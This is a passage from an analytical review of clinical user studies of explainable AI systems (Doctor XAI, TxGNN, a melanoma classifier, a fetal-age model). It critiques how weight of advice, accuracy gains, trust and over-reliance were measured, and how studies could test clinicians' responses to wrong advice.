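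weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

Suppose a nurse puts the risk at 40%, the advice puts it at 100%, and the nurse raises the estimate to 55%. The nurse moved 15 of the 60 points towards the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.25. It would be 0 if the nurse had ignored the advice and 1 if the nurse had adopted it completely.

The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice. The vertical bars also remove the direction of the change, so a nurse who lowered the estimate from 40% to 25% would score 0.25 too. Some researchers leave out the bars and count any move away from the advice as 0.

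### Doctor XAI with health workers

In *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022) used this measure to test Doctor XAI, which explains a prediction by removing groups of related diseases. They recruited health workers through an online platform and analysed the answers of 28, including 5 doctors and 20 nurses.

Each participant estimated the heart attack risk of two similar patients from their past diagnoses. For one patient, they saw only the prediction of the neural network, Doctor AI. For the other, they also saw Doctor XAI's explanation, which coloured the diagnoses that had mattered most to the prediction and marked missing diagnoses that would supposedly have changed it. The team varied which version came first.

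Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues later reported the same experiment with 41 participants, including 11 doctors, in *Co-design of Human-centered, Explainable AI for Clinical Decision Support*. Some comments appear word for word in both papers, so the two groups apparently overlap and the second result does not independently confirm the first.

| Measure | 28 participants | 41 participants |
|---|---|---|
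| Median weight of advice, prediction only | 0 | 0.12 |
| Median weight of advice, with explanation | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| P value for the difference in weight of advice | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| P value for the difference in stated trust | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| P value for the difference in confidence gained | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| P value for the difference in intention to use the system | 0.08 | 0.23 |

In the smaller group, at least half the participants didn't change their estimate when they saw only the prediction. The explanation led them to change their estimates, although they didn't report more trust in the system or gain more confidence in their estimates.

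Many also disliked the explanation. A 24-year-old doctor had expected it to make the decision easier, but found too much on the screen and said that deciding became "a lengthy and arduous process". Another participant wrote, "It is not an explanation, it just highlights the higher risk codes". Panigutti and colleagues suggest that participants may not have noticed how much the explanation influenced them, and raise a concern about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice.

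However, participants may have changed their estimates for reasons other than trust in the system. The explanation also drew their attention to particular diagnoses in a long list of codes. If it highlighted an earlier heart procedure, a nurse might have raised the estimate after noticing it, whatever the nurse thought of the system. A third version that highlighted the same diagnoses without mentioning a prediction would separate the effect of attention from the effect of trust.

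The experiment also can't show whether the explanation helped anyone tell good advice from bad. The team chose only patients whose heart attacks the model had predicted correctly, so the advice was always 100% and always right, and any move towards it was an improvement. The team acknowledges that the effect of wrong advice is still unknown.

When participants saw only the prediction, it had more influence on those who were less familiar with estimating heart attack risk (correlation −0.58 in the smaller group and −0.51 in the larger). This suggests that they would be most at risk of being misled by a wrong prediction, because they are also the least able to recognise one.

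### Redesigning the display

The participants' comments led the team to redesign the display. People found the ICD-9 codes confusing and wanted ordinary sentences. Several asked for the time between visits, the patient's symptoms and age, or some indication of how reliable the prediction was.

The first version already included a short text that a program wrote from Doctor XAI's rule. The paper gives this example, slightly shortened: the patient had a record of coronary angioplasty at least once in the last two visits, and of narrowed coronary arteries at least once in the last two visits, and had no diagnosis of diabetic nerve damage at the last visit, therefore acute heart attack. The first two conditions make medical sense. The third is odd because diabetes raises the risk of a heart attack, so a doctor would not expect the absence of a diabetic complication to be a reason for predicting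 a heart attack.

The program also loses some of the rule's detail because it can only express thresholds of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so it replaces the tree's threshold with a nearby weaker one. The kidney failure rule's threshold of 0.12 meant that the diagnosis appeared in one of the last three visits. The program would round this down to 0 and write that the patient "was diagnosed at least once". A doctor would not know that the rule depended on a recent diagnosis.

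The new display reveals information in steps:

1. A list of patients, with those at high risk highlighted.
2. The patient's basic details, such as age and sex.
3. If the doctor asks for an explanation, a sentence with the names of the relevant diseases and when they were diagnosed, without codes.
4. A timeline of those diagnoses.
5. The full medical history, where the ICD-9 codes appear only when the doctor points at a diagnosis.

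Ten members of the team, not clinicians, compared the two displays using standard usability guidelines and found the new one clearer and easier to use. One found the terminology too technical, which the team attributes to the evaluators' lack of medical training. The new display gives no estimate of reliability because the underlying model doesn't provide one. The sentence is easier to read, but it could make a wrong prediction more persuasive, and the team calls for a study with health professionals to measure the effect on trust and decisions.

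### Judging drug predictions with TxGNN's paths

Huang and colleagues tested TxGNN's paths with five clinicians, five clinical researchers and two pharmacists. Each participant decided whether they agreed with each of 16 predictions, 12 of them right and four wrong. They sometimes saw only the model's score and sometimes saw the paths as well.

| Average result | Score only | With paths | P value |
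|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the experts' judgements | 0.542 | 0.792 | 0.044 |
| Time per prediction | 18 seconds | 58 seconds | 0.001 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 0.004 |

The gain in accuracy looks large, but an expert who agreed with every prediction would have scored 0.75 without looking at a single path. Suppose an expert agrees with a share *a* of the predictions and can't tell the right ones from the wrong ones. The expert's expected accuracy is then

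accuracy = 0.75 × a + 0.25 × (1 − a)

Accuracy is 0.54 when *a* is 0.58, which matches the experts' result without paths, and 0.75 when *a* is 1. So the paths could have produced 0.21 of the 0.25 gain just by making experts more willing to agree.

Always agreeing would account for all but 0.04 of the experts' accuracy with paths. If the 192 judgements were split evenly between the two conditions, experts with paths gave 76 right answers out of 96, and someone who always agreed would have given 72. A difference of four answers is too small to show that the paths helped experts recognise errors.

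They may still have done so. Experts could reach 0.79 by accepting 79% of the right predictions and rejecting 79% of the wrong ones, which would be real discernment. They could also reach it by accepting 95% of the right ones and rejecting only 31% of the wrong ones, so readers need separate results for right and wrong predictions.

The experts also spent three times as long on each prediction when they had paths. Huang and colleagues interpret this as time spent relating the paths to their own knowledge, which may be useful. But in practice, nobody would decide whether to pursue a drug after looking at a score for 18 seconds. A fairer comparison would give the experts the same amount of time without paths and let them search the medical literature.

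After the tasks, 11 of the 12 participants agreed that the predictions and explanations were valuable. Without explanations, 8 of the 12 were unwilling to rely on the predictions. These answers are consistent with the paths mainly making the experts more willing to agree.

### Diagnosing moles with the system's reasons

The largest studies tested the melanoma system. In 2024, Chanda and colleagues had clinicians diagnose images unaided. The clinicians then diagnosed the same images in two more rounds, at least two weeks apart, first with the system's diagnosis and then with its reasons as well. The team didn't tell them that the images were the same.

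Clinicians' balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas and the share of ordinary moles they diagnosed correctly, rose from 66.2% to 72.3% when they saw the system's diagnosis alone. It rose to 73.2% when they also saw the system's reasons, but that further increase could be due to chance.

The reasons had a clearer effect on the clinicians' attitudes. Their confidence in their own diagnoses rose by 12% compared with the second round, and their trust in the system by 18%. But they trusted the system about equally whether its findings were certain or uncertain (6.95 and 6.96 out of 10), even though the text distinguished "strong evidence" of a sign from weaker evidence. If the reasons had helped clinicians decide when to trust the system, their trust should have been lower for its uncertain diagnoses.

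Average accuracy also hides differences between clinicians. With the reasons, 52 did better, 34 did worse and 30 stayed the same. Those who regularly took part in scientific discussions of dermoscopy gained the most, while those who rarely used dermoscopy declined the most. This may be because a list of signs such as thick branched lines helps only readers who can check whether the signs are there.

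*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) reports a second study, which used an improved version of the system. In it, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images each, first seeing only the system's diagnosis and then, at least two weeks later, its reasons as well. Webcams recorded where most of the dermatologists looked, and a dedicated eye tracker was used for 25.

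| Study | Balanced accuracy, diagnosis only | Balanced accuracy, diagnosis and reasons | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, 116 clinicians | 72.3% | 73.2% | 0.34 |
| 2025, all 76 dermatologists | 79.9% | 82.7% | 0.013 |
| 2025, the 51 with webcams | 77.8% | 81.0% | 0.018 |
| 2025, the 25 with an eye tracker | 84.0% | 86.3% | 0.31 |

This time the reasons did improve accuracy significantly, by 2.8 percentage points on average. Each dermatologist saw eight melanomas and eight moles, so one image accounted for 6.25 points and the average gain was less than half an image more correct per dermatologist. Results again varied, with 34 dermatologists improving, 20 doing worse and 22 not changing.

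The team suggests several reasons for the difference from 2024. The new system was more accurate, it showed only the explanation with the highest confidence, and participants no longer had to rate their confidence and trust. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which of these may have mattered.

Everyone also saw the reasons last, so some of the gain may come from practice or from having seen the images before. The team cites research showing that doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have already seen, which makes memory an unlikely explanation, though that research concerns radiology. Giving half the participants the reasons first, as in the Doctor XAI study, would have controlled for both.

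The result also has the same weakness as TxGNN's. The system alone had a balanced accuracy of 86.5% on the set of images from which the team drew the test cases, while dermatologists who saw its reasons averaged 82.7%. If the test cases were typical of that set, a dermatologist who always accepted the system's diagnosis would have beaten that average. A small gain could therefore come from dermatologists deferring to the system more often, without getting better at spotting its errors.

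The eye tracking gives some idea of the dermatologists' effort. Their eyes stopped at more points when they disagreed with the system than when they agreed, averaging 19.6 against 14.2 without reasons and 22.7 against 16.7 with them. The reasons didn't reduce this effort, and for images that the system got wrong the team found no significant difference between the two rounds. Eye tracking doesn't show why people look where they do, so the extra attention could be a careful check of the reasons or simply the time it takes to read them.

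### Explanations without an ontology

Other studies suggest these mixed results aren't limited to ontologies. In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023) asked 32 physicians in Vienna to estimate the survival chances of 59 critically ill patients. The physicians believed two AI systems were advising them, one of which explained its advice. In fact, both systems gave the same estimates, and the explanation was a chart of influential factors with randomly generated values.

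The median weight of advice was 0.31 with the chart and 0.35 without it, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.115). In 30% of cases the physicians didn't change their estimate, and in the rest they typically moved about halfway to the advice. When the team later asked them how much they had trusted each system, those who remembered gave a median of 7 out of 10 to the system with explanations and 4 to the one without.

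This result is the reverse of the Doctor XAI result, where the explanation changed estimates but not stated trust. Because the chart was meaningless, the result can't show that good explanations have no effect on advice-taking. But it shows that people can report more trust because of an explanation that contains no information about the prediction, so trust questionnaires are poor evidence that an explanation is informative.

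*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) reports an Oxford study in which ten clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. The system explained its estimates by comparing parts of the image with parts of images from its training data. Clinicians were off by 23.5 days on average without help, by 15.7 days with the system's estimate, and by 14.3 days when they also saw the explanation. The improvement from adding the explanation was not significant, and the system alone was off by only 9.4 days.

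Participants again reacted in opposite ways, which the average did not show. One agreed with the system 49% of the time before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another went from 97% to 69%. Some made larger errors with the explanations than without them. Participants who found the explanations helpful were more likely to improve, but nothing the team knew beforehand, including participants' experience and opinions of AI, predicted who would improve. With ten participants, the study could have missed all but very strong predictors.

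Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, tested a more interactive system with 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians. The system shows how a patient's risk has changed over time and which measurements affect it, and uses a language model to summarise the findings. Clinicians found the work less demanding and felt more confident, but their diagnoses were about as accurate as before. Senior clinicians used the interactive features more, often to challenge the system's reasoning, while junior clinicians used the system to organise their own analysis.

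In this study and the 2024 melanoma study, doctors' confidence rose without a clear gain in accuracy. That can be harmful, because a confident doctor may be less likely to order another test or ask a colleague.

### Over-reliance

Over-reliance means following a system when it is wrong, or when one's own judgement is better. Nicolson and colleagues classify each decision by comparing the errors of the clinician and the model:

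| | The model's estimate was better | The clinician's own estimate was better |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician relied on the model | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| Clinician did not rely on the model | Under-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

For example, suppose a fetus is 200 days old. If a sonographer first estimates 180 days and the model estimates 210, relying on the model is appropriate. If the sonographer first estimates 195 days and the model estimates 230, relying on the model is over-reliance.

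Clinicians relied on the model appropriately in 65.8% of cases without explanations and 69.2% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. With explanations, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance. The model was much more accurate than the clinicians at this task, which they don't normally do by eye, so they made more errors by ignoring it than by following it.

The balance would be different if the model were wrong more often. Nicolson and colleagues cite an earlier study of antidepressant choices, in which explanations of wrong predictions made clinicians' decisions worse. Zhu and colleagues cite a different study, in which inexperienced clinicians followed wrong advice even though they said they were sceptical of it.

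Weight of advice can't detect this harm by itself. Suppose a doctor puts a patient's risk of a heart attack at 20%, the advice is 80%, and the doctor settles on 50%. The weight of advice is 0.5 whether or not the patient has a heart attack, but the advice has improved the estimate if the patient has one and made it worse if not.

In the 2024 melanoma study, clinicians agreed with the system in 77.1% of cases without its reasons and 79.5% with them, a significant increase. If the system was right 81% of the time, agreement rose by about two points when it was correct and about five points when it was wrong, though it made too few errors for that difference to be certain.

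### Testing with wrong advice

A study that includes wrong advice has to pair it with explanations as convincing as those the system would produce. If researchers write obviously bad explanations, clinicians will easily reject the advice and the system will look safer than it is.

This matters particularly for explanations based on ontologies and knowledge graphs, which can support a wrong conclusion with true facts, as the path from repaglinide to Alzheimer's disease did. A doctor who checks each statement may find nothing wrong and conclude that the prediction is sound.

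The studies of ontology-based systems contain little evidence of this kind. The Doctor XAI study included no wrong advice. In the TxGNN study, each expert saw four wrong predictions, or about two with paths and two without if the team split them evenly. In the 2024 melanoma study, each clinician saw 15 images, and a system that is right 81% of the time would get about three of them wrong. This helps explain why the result for the wrong cases was so uncertain.

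Halving the uncertainty would take roughly four times as many wrong diagnoses. To see 12 of them at the system's natural error rate, each clinician would have to look at about 63 images, but participants in the pilot for the 2025 study got tired when they saw more than 20. Researchers could add wrong diagnoses instead, but clinicians would soon notice that the system was unreliable and trust it less than they would in a clinic. Recruiting about four times as many clinicians would avoid both problems, though it would be expensive.

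A good study would also need at least three groups: one that sees only the prediction, one that also sees the system's explanation, and one that instead sees the prediction with a medically plausible path the model had not used. If the second and third groups followed wrong advice equally often, and more often than the first, the medical content would be persuading them whether or not it reflected the model's reasons. Laxar and colleagues took a step in this direction with their random chart, but they compared it only with no explanation.

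Changing how clinicians use the advice may also help. Panigutti and colleagues cite research suggesting that a system may have to force its users to think analytically when its explanations take effort to judge. One way is to have doctors write down their own diagnosis before they see the system's. Their experiment did this to calculate the weight of advice, and participants still moved towards the advice when they saw an explanation. Since all the advice was right, the experiment can't show whether answering first would have protected participants from an error.
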